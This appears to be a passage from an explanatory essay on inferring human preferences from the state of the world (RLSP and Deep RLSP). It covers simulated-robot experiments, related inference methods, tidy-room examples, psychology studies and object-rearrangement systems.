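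*BiTrajDiff* (Qing, Chi and colleagues, 2025) generates a sequence of states that ends in a chosen state. It uses a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a plausible sequence. A separate network then fills in the action between each state and the next. Because the model produces all the states together, it might avoid some of the errors that build up when each guess depends on the last. The method is designed to enlarge sets of recorded behaviour that already include rewards. For example, if the recordings contain movement in two rooms but none through the door between them, the model can join a past in one room to a future in the other.

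To infer rewards, a learned model would have to generate the pasts of an Alice with weights θ, and do so again whenever θ changed. But a model trained on recordings imitates the behavior in them. One could weight each generated past by how much more likely its actions are under Alice's policy than under the recorded one. But this weight is a product of one ratio per action, so over a long past a few samples would soon dominate the average. Qing and colleagues can also use their model to generate pasts with a high total reward, but this relies on the rewards in the recordings, and the robot doesn't know Alice's reward.

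Other work uses backward prediction for different purposes. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) adds a reverse model to DreamerV3, an agent that learns a latent model of its world. The reverse model predicts the previous latent state from the current state and the last action, much like Deep RLSP's inverse environment dynamics. This helps show users how the world would have had to differ for the agent to choose another action. *Σ-LeWM* (2026) trains a robot's world model to predict backwards as well as forwards because this improves the latent states, but uses only the forward predictions for planning.

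In *Time-Reversed Imaging*, Bacca, Conteras and colleagues (2026) reconstruct the recent past of real scenes from heat and ultraviolet traces. They recorded 100 scenes in which people sat down, touched things, moved objects, or spread and cleaned up liquids, and kept recording for up to three minutes afterwards. A vision-language model uses the traces to name the most likely event, and a diffusion model edits the photograph to show the scene before the trace was left. They argue that a single ordinary photograph is consistent with an unlimited number of pasts, and that the physical traces narrow these down. The method produces one likely event, such as somebody sitting on a chair. To learn why the person sat there, a robot would also need to know how probable that event is under different rewards, compared with everything else the person could have done.

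## Tests on simulated robots

Lindner and colleagues first tested Deep RLSP on the gridworlds from 2019, using the features that Shah and colleagues had written by hand. The test therefore covered the simulated pasts and the gradient but not the feature encoder. From a single observed state, Deep RLSP led to the desired behaviour in every gridworld where the exact algorithm had done so. This shows that sampling some pasts can replace adding up all of them, at least in worlds this small.

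Lindner and colleagues chose λ, which here multiplies the inferred reward, by raising it from zero until the robot's behaviour changed. This works only if the first change is the right change. In the earlier ten-step example, with inferred weights of −0.73 on broken vases and 0.5 on the black door, the robot at first goes through the vase. At λ = 0.30 it starts going round the vase, as Alice wants, and the search ends. But if the weight on the black door had been 3, the first change would have come at λ = 0.22, and the robot would have stayed at the black door.

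AverageFeatures, a simpler method Lindner and colleagues used for comparison, failed in most of the gridworlds. It ignores the past and uses the features of the observed state as the reward weights. A room with an intact vase has zero broken vases, so the weight on broken vases is zero and the robot walks through the vase. The weight would be zero whether Alice had carefully avoided the vase for years or had never been near it, so a robot in this room can't learn anything about vases without some account of the past.

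### The robots and the methods

The main experiments used three robots simulated in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that researchers often use to test reinforcement learning. The simplest is the inverted pendulum, a pole hinged to a moving cart. The half-cheetah has nine rigid segments and eight joints, six of them with motors, according to *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026). The hopper has a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a single foot, according to *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026). The usual tasks are to keep the pole upright by moving the cart back and forth, and to make the other two robots move forwards as fast as possible. Lindner and colleagues added the task of making the half-cheetah run backwards.

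For each task, Lindner and colleagues trained an expert policy on the true reward, with no human involved, and took 1, 10 or 50 states from its runs. Deep RLSP received these states but not the reward. The researchers then scored the resulting behaviour by the true reward and averaged the scores over three repetitions of the whole experiment, each with different random numbers.

The observed states came from the middle of the expert's runs, whereas the exact algorithm treats the observed state as the end of a person's past. In an interview on the podcast TalkRL, Shah said that the observed state could reasonably be either the last state of a trajectory or a random state from an infinitely long one. The second reading is more natural for a running robot, since nothing special happens at the moment of observation. Chandra and colleagues built their own method around this idea, assuming that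 an observer is equally likely to see a person at any point along a path.

Besides AverageFeatures, the tests included two other comparison methods, Waypoints and GAIL. Waypoints scores a state by its similarity to the closest observed state. With one observed state this is the same as AverageFeatures, but with several it avoids blending them into an average that the expert may never have visited. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) trains a discriminator network to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and trains the learner to fool it. GAIL received the expert's actions as well as its states.

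This gave GAIL more information about each moment, but GAIL normally learns from whole demonstrations, and a single state and action give its discriminator very little to learn from. GAIL learned a good policy only for the pendulum, which shows that ordinary imitation needs more data than this. The result isn't evidence that Deep RLSP's added complexity is useful, because AverageFeatures also works from a single state and is far simpler.

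### Running without simulating the past

With one observed state, AverageFeatures scored higher than Deep RLSP on both of the cheetah's running tasks. In the standard version of this robot, an episode has 1,000 steps and the reward at each step is mostly the robot's speed, so dividing the score by 1,000 gives a rough average speed in metres per second:

| Cheetah's task | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures | Rough speeds (m/s) |
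|---|---|---|---|
| running forwards | 4,591 | 6,466 | 4.6 and 6.5 |
| running backwards | 5,730 | 12,443 | 5.7 and 12.4 |

Three seeds are too few to rank the methods precisely, especially since the forward scores are close. But simulating the past was clearly unnecessary for these tasks, because a method that doesn't do it still made the cheetah run in the right direction. Lindner and colleagues accept this, though it surprised them, and conclude that a single state specifies running very well, even without knowledge of the dynamics beyond what the learned features contain.

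The contents of the state explain much of this. Nine of the cheetah's 17 numbers are velocities, including its forward speed, though the state leaves out how far the robot has travelled. The true reward is therefore close to one of the numbers the method receives. That number is unusually high in a state from the middle of a sprint, so a reward for resembling the state is likely to include a reward for speed. Lindner and colleagues say in their plain-language account that the velocities make the task a little easier than it sounds.

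AverageFeatures may even benefit from being crude. It multiplies each feature of a new state by the same feature of the observed state and adds up the results. If one feature roughly measures speed, a cheetah that runs twice as fast as the expert gets twice the reward for that feature. AverageFeatures therefore rewards exaggerated versions of the observed state, which is right when the true task is to go as fast as possible. Deep RLSP instead adjusts its weights until the modelled cheetah's features match those in the simulated past, and any error in the inverse models affects the match.

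A more recent system shows how far one can get by turning a single state directly into a task. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BFM-Zero*, trained a policy for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 controlled joints. The policy takes a list of numbers z as input and tries to maximise the reward

r(s) = φ(s)·z

where φ(s) is a list of learned features. To make the robot take up a pose, a user gives the system that pose, and a network B computes z = B(pose). The robot then moves into the pose without further training. This works on the real robot as well as in simulation.

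Like AverageFeatures, this method takes its weights directly from the desired state, but its features are better suited to the task. Deep RLSP's encoder learns to reconstruct states, whereas Li and colleagues train B and a second network F so that F(s, a, z)·B(s′) approximates how often the robot will later visit state s′ if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy for z. The features φ are a rescaled B, so they contain information about which states lead to which others. The system therefore learns a good deal about the dynamics in advance and doesn't need to simulate a past for each pose. However, the user has already decided that the pose is the goal, so an intact vase in a corner would be part of the target whether or not anybody cared about it.

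### The pendulum and the hopper

AverageFeatures worked for running but failed on the pendulum, perhaps partly because balancing requires a nonlinear feature. Faster is better in running, but a balanced pole has to stay at an angle of zero, the middle of its range. A reward that is linear in the angle can only favour leaning one way or the other, so the encoder would have to supply a feature that is highest when the pole is upright.

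Deep RLSP did better on average, but its results are hard to interpret. With one observed state, its three runs averaged 303, with a standard error of 299. In the standard version of the task, the robot gets one point for every step on which the pole stays up, to a maximum of 1,000. Scores can't be negative, so the standard error of three scores averaging 303 is at most 303, which occurs when two of them are zero. The published figure is close to that limit, so one run must have earned nearly all the points. If the two lower scores were equal, the three runs scored about 4, 4 and 901.

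Deep RLSP apparently learned to balance the pole once and failed completely twice, so its average score of 303 is not close to the score of any run. With three runs, the usual 95% confidence interval extends 4.3 standard errors on either side of the average, which here makes it wider than the whole range of possible scores. The one success is still of some interest, because a policy is unlikely to keep the pole up for 900 steps by accident. But the models for this task had also trained on expert runs. Although nothing in those runs identified balancing as the goal, a robot in a home could hardly count on having recordings of exactly the behaviour it is supposed to infer.

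The hopper raises a different problem, because its score depends heavily on what happens when it falls. In the standard version, the robot gets one point per step for staying upright, plus its forward speed, and the episode ends when it falls. A hopper that moves forwards at one metre per second and falls after 50 steps scores about 100, while one that stands still for 1,000 steps scores about 1,000.

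In the experiments, policies from Deep RLSP hopped but often fell, while those from GAIL tended to stand still or topple slowly, which earned them more points. Lindner and colleagues therefore scored the same policies again in a version where a fall loses points but doesn't end the episode. Deep RLSP and AverageFeatures both did much better there. Robots that hardly move have an advantage in the first version, while robots that can't stay upright can still score well in the second. Together, the scores suggest that Deep RLSP picked up the general aim of the task but did not learn to carry it out safely.

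The velocities probably mattered for the hopper as well. A step in the standard simulator lasts 0.008 seconds. Even the longest simulated past, ten steps, therefore covers less than a tenth of a second, which is too short for a whole hop. If Deep RLSP inferred that the hopper should move forwards, most of the evidence must have been in the observed state.

### Balancing and jumping

The running tasks already have simple reward functions, so they don't require Deep RLSP. Lindner and colleagues also tested it on behaviour that is hard to describe with a reward. They used DADS, an algorithm that trains an agent, without any reward, to behave in varied ways with predictable results. From the skills DADS produced for the cheetah, they chose balancing on its front leg and jumping. Deep RLSP again received one or more states from each skill.

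This was the only test in which the full method clearly did better than the simpler ones. From a single state, Deep RLSP learned a recognisable version of balancing, though Lindner and colleagues say in their plain-language account that the cheetah doesn't seem particularly good at it and that its head sometimes touches the ground.

They explain the success by noting that very few kinds of behaviour end with the cheetah in that position. Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2025), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, give a general form of this argument. They study how to infer a person's goal g from a recorded trajectory τ, on the assumption that a single goal state can sum up many useful tasks. In a model like Ziebart's, the posterior is

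p(g | τ) ∝ p(g) exp(R_g(τ) − ln Z_g)

where R_g(τ) is the total reward of the trajectory if g is the goal. Z_g adds up the exponentials of the rewards for all possible trajectories, weighted by the chance events in each. It is large for a goal that the person could easily reach by accident. Wantlin and colleagues prove that one family of methods, which includes the approach behind BFM-Zero, can infer the wrong goal from demonstrations because it leaves Z_g out.

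For example, suppose a cheetah chooses once among ten actions. Nine of them leave it on the ground and one leaves it balancing, and reaching its goal is worth 2. If an observer finds it on the ground, the odds that this was its goal, rather than balancing, are only 1.8 to 1. If the observer finds it balancing, the odds that it meant to balance are 30 to 1. Without Z_g, both would be 7.4 to 1. (All of these assume that the two goals were equally likely beforehand.)

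Deep RLSP makes this correction through its forward runs. In a deterministic world, the gradient of ln Z equals the modelled cheetah's expected feature counts, which the algorithm subtracts. A feature that appears in almost any behaviour is common in both the backward and the forward runs, so it gets little weight. AverageFeatures doesn't subtract anything, so it rewards such a feature as much as one that takes effort to produce. This could explain why it worked well enough for running, where speed stands out anyway, but worse for a skill that depends on a particular combination of joint positions.

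A state from the middle of a jump is less informative than one from a balancing skill. A balancing cheetah stays in nearly the same position, so one state describes most of what it does. If it spends 90% of its time near that position, and a running cheetah spends 0.1% of its time near it, a random snapshot of the position favours balancing over running by 900 to 1. A jumping cheetah might be in a given mid-air position 5% of the time, and a running one 4% of the time, because its feet also leave the ground. A snapshot of that position favours jumping over running by only 1.25 to 1.

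Jumping is also a cycle of crouching, pushing off, flying and landing. A reward for the features of the flying phase does not directly reward the crouch, even though the next jump depends on it. Half a second of backward simulation can recover part of the cycle, but probably not all of it. Using 10 or 50 states helps because they are likely to come from different phases.

The evidence for these skills comes from watching videos, because DADS provides no true reward for balancing to score the learned behaviour against. Lindner and colleagues also tried to measure the resemblance with a discriminator, but the results were inconclusive. One difficulty is that a discriminator can separate two policies by any consistent difference. If the learned cheetah balances well but holds its back leg at a slightly different angle, the discriminator may reject it as easily as it rejects a cheetah lying on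 the ground.

The people who judged these videos had designed the method and knew which policy they were watching. Video is still a reasonable way to judge whether a robot is balancing, and most viewers would probably agree about the clearest cases. Chandra and colleagues recruited 200 participants to say what they inferred from snapshots, and compared the answers with their algorithm's. Having a similar panel judge Deep RLSP's videos, without knowing which method had produced them, would have made the claim that the full method was better much stronger at little extra cost.

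### When more optimisation makes things worse

Lindner and colleagues list optimising the learned reward harder among the variants that failed. If the reward were right, a better optimiser should have produced a better imitation, but the behaviour got worse.

The learned reward is reliable only near the states that the algorithm has compared. Suppose a balancing cheetah's hips are higher in the simulated pasts than under the current policy, so Deep RLSP gives height a positive weight. A policy with limited training lifts the hips and starts to balance. With more training, it may learn to raise them further by throwing the cheetah into the air or turning it over, because a linear reward keeps increasing with height even after the hips are high enough.

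In principle, the algorithm could correct this. Once the modelled cheetah started throwing itself about, its forward runs would contain more height than the simulated past, and the next update would lower the weight. But if someone stops the algorithm and then optimises the final reward for much longer, there are no further updates to compare the new behaviour with the simulated past.

Deep RLSP produced a reward and a policy that worked together under limited training, but the reward did not describe balancing well enough for a stronger optimiser to maximise it safely. This matters less for imitation, because the user already wants the learned policy. A household robot would have to use the inferred reward for a different job, so it could not simply keep the policy.

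### How far the robots are from a room

In these experiments, the "human" and the robot had the same body. Lindner and colleagues point out that this let them use the inferred policy directly as the robot's policy, which would not be possible in a realistic application. Alice has two hands and walks round her vase, while a cleaning robot may have wheels and no hands. To learn from her, the robot would have to simulate her actions with a model of her body, then plan its own actions with a model of its own body.

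The expert also suited the method unusually well. For the running tasks, it was a policy trained by soft actor-critic, the algorithm that Deep RLSP also uses to model the person. It was trained on one fixed reward until it performed well, and it had no habits or false beliefs about the simulator. These tests therefore provide little evidence about whether the model of a noisily rational person fits real people.

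Another difference is that a running cheetah changes almost nothing except itself. The state contains its joints and velocities, but no objects that it has moved, broken or left alone. The original argument depends on such lasting traces, in rooms where most things are at rest. One could test part of this difference in MuJoCo by giving Deep RLSP only the cheetah's positions and angles. It would then have to infer from the pose alone whether the robot was running forwards or backwards.

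The robots also had no separate instruction to carry out and nothing to damage on the way. Lindner and colleagues describe Deep RLSP as promising for learning constraints such as not breaking vases, but they concentrated on imitation and left constraints for later work. They showed that one state from the middle of an artificial agent's run, including joint velocities, can be enough for a learner with the same body to pick up a skill.

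Deep RLSP still needs considerably less data. By their account, training the cheetah to run forwards from human feedback took 750 comparisons between video clips, while Deep RLSP needed one state and no feedback. But this saves data only if somebody else has already produced the state, and in these experiments, producing it meant training an expert on the reward that Deep RLSP was supposed to do without.

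## Inferring what people want from a tidy room

People usually explain RLSP with the example of a tidy room, but the published tests of RLSP and Deep RLSP don't include one. Shah and Krasheninnikov apply the argument about the vase to a clean floor, since people who didn't care about it would at some point have walked across it in dirty shoes. Lindner and colleagues describe an elaborate house of cards that any visitor would take care not to knock over, and Jeon and colleagues mention shoes lined up at an entrance. Nobody computed a likelihood for these illustrations or collected data from a home.

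Shah and colleagues claim, based on experiments, that the observed state can reveal "preferences for how the environment should be organized". Their evidence is the apple and battery gridworlds. In both, Alice moved an object to where she wanted it, which is part of tidying, but nothing in these worlds can be sorted or lined up. The 2021 experiments add only simulated robots. The 2021 paper mentions a messy room only once, in a sentence about what the method can't do.

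### Shoes at the door

Suppose Alice comes home and kicks off a pair of shoes, and each shoe is equally likely to end up pointing in any of eight directions. The pair is lined up only if both shoes point at the wall, which happens by chance once in 64 times. Three pairs would all line up by chance about once in 262,000 times, so a robot that sees all six shoes pointing at the wall can be almost certain that this wasn't luck.

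Even if the shoes didn't end up in line by luck, Alice might have lined them up on purpose without caring whether they were tidy. How likely that is depends on the effort. RLSP's reward depends only on states, so it doesn't penalize the act of bending down, and effort matters only through the reward Alice gives up elsewhere. If lining up the shoes takes three steps that she would otherwise spend on the sofa, at 1 unit of reward per step, she gives up 3 units.

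Treat this as a single decision. Let w be the reward for lined-up shoes, c the cost of the effort, and q the probability that kicked-off shoes land in line. The soft value equations then have her line them up with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(c − (1 − q)w))

and the robot finds them lined up with probability P + (1 − P)q. The table shows how strongly this observation favours an Alice who cares (w = 3) over one who doesn't (w = 0):

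| Cost of the effort | One pair | Three pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |
| 3 | 8.0 to 1 | 10.5 to 1 |
| 6 | 3.3 to 1 | 19 to 1 |

If lining up the shoes takes no effort, the robot learns little about Alice from a tidy row, however many shoes there are, because an indifferent Alice would line them up half the time. The row is more informative when lining up takes effort, but only if the shoes are unlikely to end up that way by chance. With one pair and an effort penalty of 6, even an Alice who cares rarely lines them up, and a good share of the tidy pairs the robot might find are accidents.

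The shoes also differ from the vase, which became stronger evidence with every trip it survived. Alice makes a new decision about her shoes each time she comes home, so they are evidence only of her last decision. The odds are therefore still 8 to 1 even if she has lived there for ten years.

A house of cards is at the other extreme. If it took twenty placements, and an indifferent builder had a one-half chance of going on to each one, that builder would finish about once in a million attempts. A finished house is therefore strong evidence that somebody wanted to build it. It is weaker evidence that they want it to stay up, since some people enjoy the building and then knock the house down. RLSP can't represent that enjoyment because its reward depends only on the state of the world, not on actions, so it would attribute all the effort to a desire for the finished house.

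The same row of shoes can also reflect different wishes. Alice may like how it looks, or she may have tripped over a boot last week and want the doorway clear. In the second case, she would be happy for a robot to put the shoes in a cupboard. But if the only relevant feature is "shoes lined up", RLSP will put the weight on that feature, and the robot will leave the shoes where they are.

### Bob is too busy to clean

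Lindner and colleagues give the opposite case, in which Bob's room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. It would be hard to infer from the mess how clean he would ideally like the room to be.

Suppose Bob spends an evening either cleaning, which gives him a clean room worth w, or working, which is worth b. The room stays messy with probability 1 / (1 + e^(w − b)). If a robot sees the messy room but leaves work out of its model, it sets b to zero. With a standard normal prior on w, it then estimates w at −0.40 and concludes that Bob mildly prefers the mess. If it knows that he had a deadline worth 5 units, its estimate is −0.01, so the mess gives it practically no information about w. If it knows that he works but not how much the work matters to him, and has the same prior on b, it attributes the mess equally to a low w and a high b, as it did with the train and the batteries.

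Bob may be Boltzmann-rational, and his preferences needn't have changed. The argument's starting premise, that people have already optimized the state of the room for what they want, fails here. Bob optimized how he spent his evening, and the state of the room is a by-product of that choice. It reflects his taste in rooms only to the extent that he had time to act on it.

A clean room would be very informative under the same deadline. A Bob who cares about cleanliness (w = 3) cleans 12% of the time and an indifferent Bob 0.7% of the time, so a clean room favours the caring Bob by about 18 to 1. A messy room favours the indifferent Bob by only 1.1 to 1, because the deadline can keep even a caring Bob from cleaning.

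This matters because a cleaning robot changes what Bob has to give up for a clean room. Before he owned one, he never had to decide whether he wanted a clean room if he could have it without giving anything up. Even a correct estimate of how he trades cleaning against work is of little use to the robot unless it can separate how much he values each.

### How people read traces

Lindner and colleagues also use the house of cards to make an argument about human psychology. A visitor has probably never seen one before, they argue, and evolution can't have prepared anybody for it, so the visitor must be reasoning about the effort somebody put into building it.

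Psychologists have tested a simpler inference of this kind. In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger (2022) showed 40 people 23 floor plans. Each was a 7-by-7 grid with three possible goals in the corners, up to three doors and a small pile of cookie crumbs. Participants used sliders to rate how likely it was that somebody had been heading for each goal and, if there was more than one door, had come in through each one.

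The researchers compared these ratings with a model that they had registered in advance. Its likelihood is

p(crumbs | door, goal) = Σ p(crumbs | path) p(path | door, goal)

where the sum runs over all paths. This is close to the RLSP likelihood, for a person who mostly takes efficient routes. The main addition is a rule for how paths leave traces. The crumbs are equally likely to fall on any square of the path, so if a path of 4 squares and one of 12 both cross the pile, the shorter one is three times as likely to have left crumbs there.

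The model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at r = 0.94, and they matched both people's best guesses and their uncertainty. The main alternative was a regression that used the distances from the crumbs to the goals and doors, without considering paths. It reached only 0.49, even though the researchers had trained it on the participants' answers. When 160 participants also saw where the person had gone on nine earlier visits, the original model still reached 0.91.

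In a further experiment, 40 participants drew the path they thought the person had taken. On average, the model gave these paths about 17,000 times the probability that a random walker would. A random walker is an easy baseline to beat, because few people would expect somebody to wander at random. A more informative result is that the doors and goals of the drawn paths correlated with the ratings from the first experiment at 0.89, as one would expect if people rate the goals by imagining the paths.

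The last experiment showed 40 participants two piles of crumbs and asked whether one or two people had been in the room. The fit was weaker, at 0.76, and with only 15 floor plans, the 95% interval runs from 0.43 to 0.91. The corresponding regression reached 0.19.

These results are good evidence that people can infer an action from the trace it left. They don't test whether people infer a preference for tidiness from a tidy room. Nobody wanted the crumbs where they fell, whereas the shoes matter because somebody may have wanted them in a row. The participants also knew that a person had been there and had walked straight to one goal. Lopez-Brau and colleagues say that such judgements require only an expectation of efficient movement, and no theory of what the person believed or felt.

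Other experiments are closer to tidying. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner's (2024) review *Traces of Our Past* reports that even infants associate the creation of order with an agent. Among people more generally, this tendency can disappear or reverse when a natural force like gravity could have produced the order. People therefore seem to use something like RLSP's dynamics to decide which features of a scene need a person to explain them. They can also judge which of two block towers took more effort to build.

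But people don't always reconstruct what happened. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner note that somebody who sees a messy room may call its owner disorganized, apparently without imagining any particular actions. This shortcut would be unfair to Bob, much as the robot was when it ignored his deadline.

### Learning from arranged rooms

Robotics researchers have mostly taken the more direct route of asking people to arrange things and learning from the results. Kapelyukh and Johns (2021), in *My House, My Rules*, collected arrangements from 75 users of a 3D simulator, who tidied a dining table, an office desk and two scenes of abstract shapes. One network in their system, NeatNet, compresses a user's arrangements into a short list of numbers, and a second uses the list to predict where that user would put each object. They trained NeatNet on arrangements from 67 of the users, and the other 8 judged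 the results.

These eight people scored tidiness from 0 to 10. When NeatNet had seen their own arrangement of a scene and had to reproduce it, they gave the result 8.76 on average, slightly more than the 8.51 they gave an exact copy of their arrangement. Kapelyukh and Johns explain that users place things a little carelessly, and that NeatNet corrects this using what it has learned from other people. On the dining table, NeatNet placed a missing object 2.6 centimetres from where the user had put it, compared with 10.4 centimetres for the average position among the training users. Eight people is a small sample, but no test of RLSP has included real people scoring results against their own preferences.

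Homes contain many more objects and much less consistent people. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, had 72 users arrange household objects in pantries, fridges, bathroom cabinets, dressers and display shelves, with six arrangements from each user. By removing objects from these, they made 110,000 test cases in which a system has to put the missing objects back. Their own system, ContextSortLM, has a language model turn a user's earlier arrangements into rules that allow several places for the same object, then apply the rules to the half-filled shelf in front of it. For new users, the share of objects in the right place was:

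| System | What it learns the user's preferences from | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| NeatNet | earlier arrangements | 0.28 |
| ConSOR | the current scene only | 0.37 |
| TidyBot variant | one earlier arrangement | 0.44 |
| ContextSortLM | earlier arrangements and the current scene | 0.59 |

NeatNet had little training data for each environment here, and only the two best systems in the table use a language model, so the ranking doesn't reflect differences in the sources of information alone. The language model was a 2023 version of GPT-4, and a current one might score higher. Still, ConSOR's result gives a rough idea of how much an earlier system could infer from one look at a partly filled shelf. Exact matches may be too strict a test, because people accept more than one arrangement. When 108 raters compared the outputs of four systems, they tolerated most variations, but in one group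 of environments, 27% found that none of the four matched the user's preferences.

All these systems assume that an arrangement shows what the user wants. That is reasonable for the training data, because the researchers had asked people to arrange the objects. But in a home, many things are just where somebody happened to put them down. A cup may be on Alice's desk because she keeps her pens in it, or because she finished her coffee there an hour ago. A system that learns only from positions would infer in both cases that cups belong on the desk. A robot with a model of effort and of how cups get moved around could largely disregard the used cup, as it could the dust on the vase.

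Ramachandruni and Chernova report a version of this problem. A coffee mug left in the fridge at random can distort the rules that ContextSortLM writes, and they want it to ignore such outliers. Ignoring whatever is rare would help with the mug, but it would also discard an unusual placement that someone had chosen carefully, such as insulin kept on its own shelf in the fridge. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) criticises earlier methods more broadly for typically assuming that everything already in the room is in its right place. Its own system allows for misplaced objects, refers uncertain decisions to a language model and leaves irrelevant objects alone. This is a sensible precaution in Bob's room, though a system could recognise that a shirt is out of place without knowing whether he minds.

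A learned list of numbers also doesn't show why a person put something where they did. Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, propose four reasons: the object fits the space, it is within easy reach, it is near things used for the same task, or it is where most people would look for it. They had 63 participants arrange a kitchen and a living room on screen, then rate statements such as "I placed each item based on my everyday routine". The answers supported treating the four reasons as distinct. A planner that maximised a weighted sum of four scores, with weights taken from participants, produced arrangements close to people's own.

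The score for easy reach compares how often a person uses each object with how accessible its place is, so it measures the effort that an arrangement will save later. RLSP instead considers the effort that somebody has already spent. A kettle at the front of the counter scores well for easy reach whether Alice chose the spot or never put the kettle away.

The study by Fashae and colleagues also resembles the household-chores experiment suggested earlier as a test for RLSP. In half of the tasks, participants started from an existing layout and changed it until they liked it, rating their satisfaction before and after. The study therefore provides the start state, the final state and each participant's opinion of both. However, dragging an object across a screen takes almost no time or effort, so a test of RLSP would have to make each move take time. Otherwise, no participant would, like Bob,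 leave a mess they dislike because they have something better to do.
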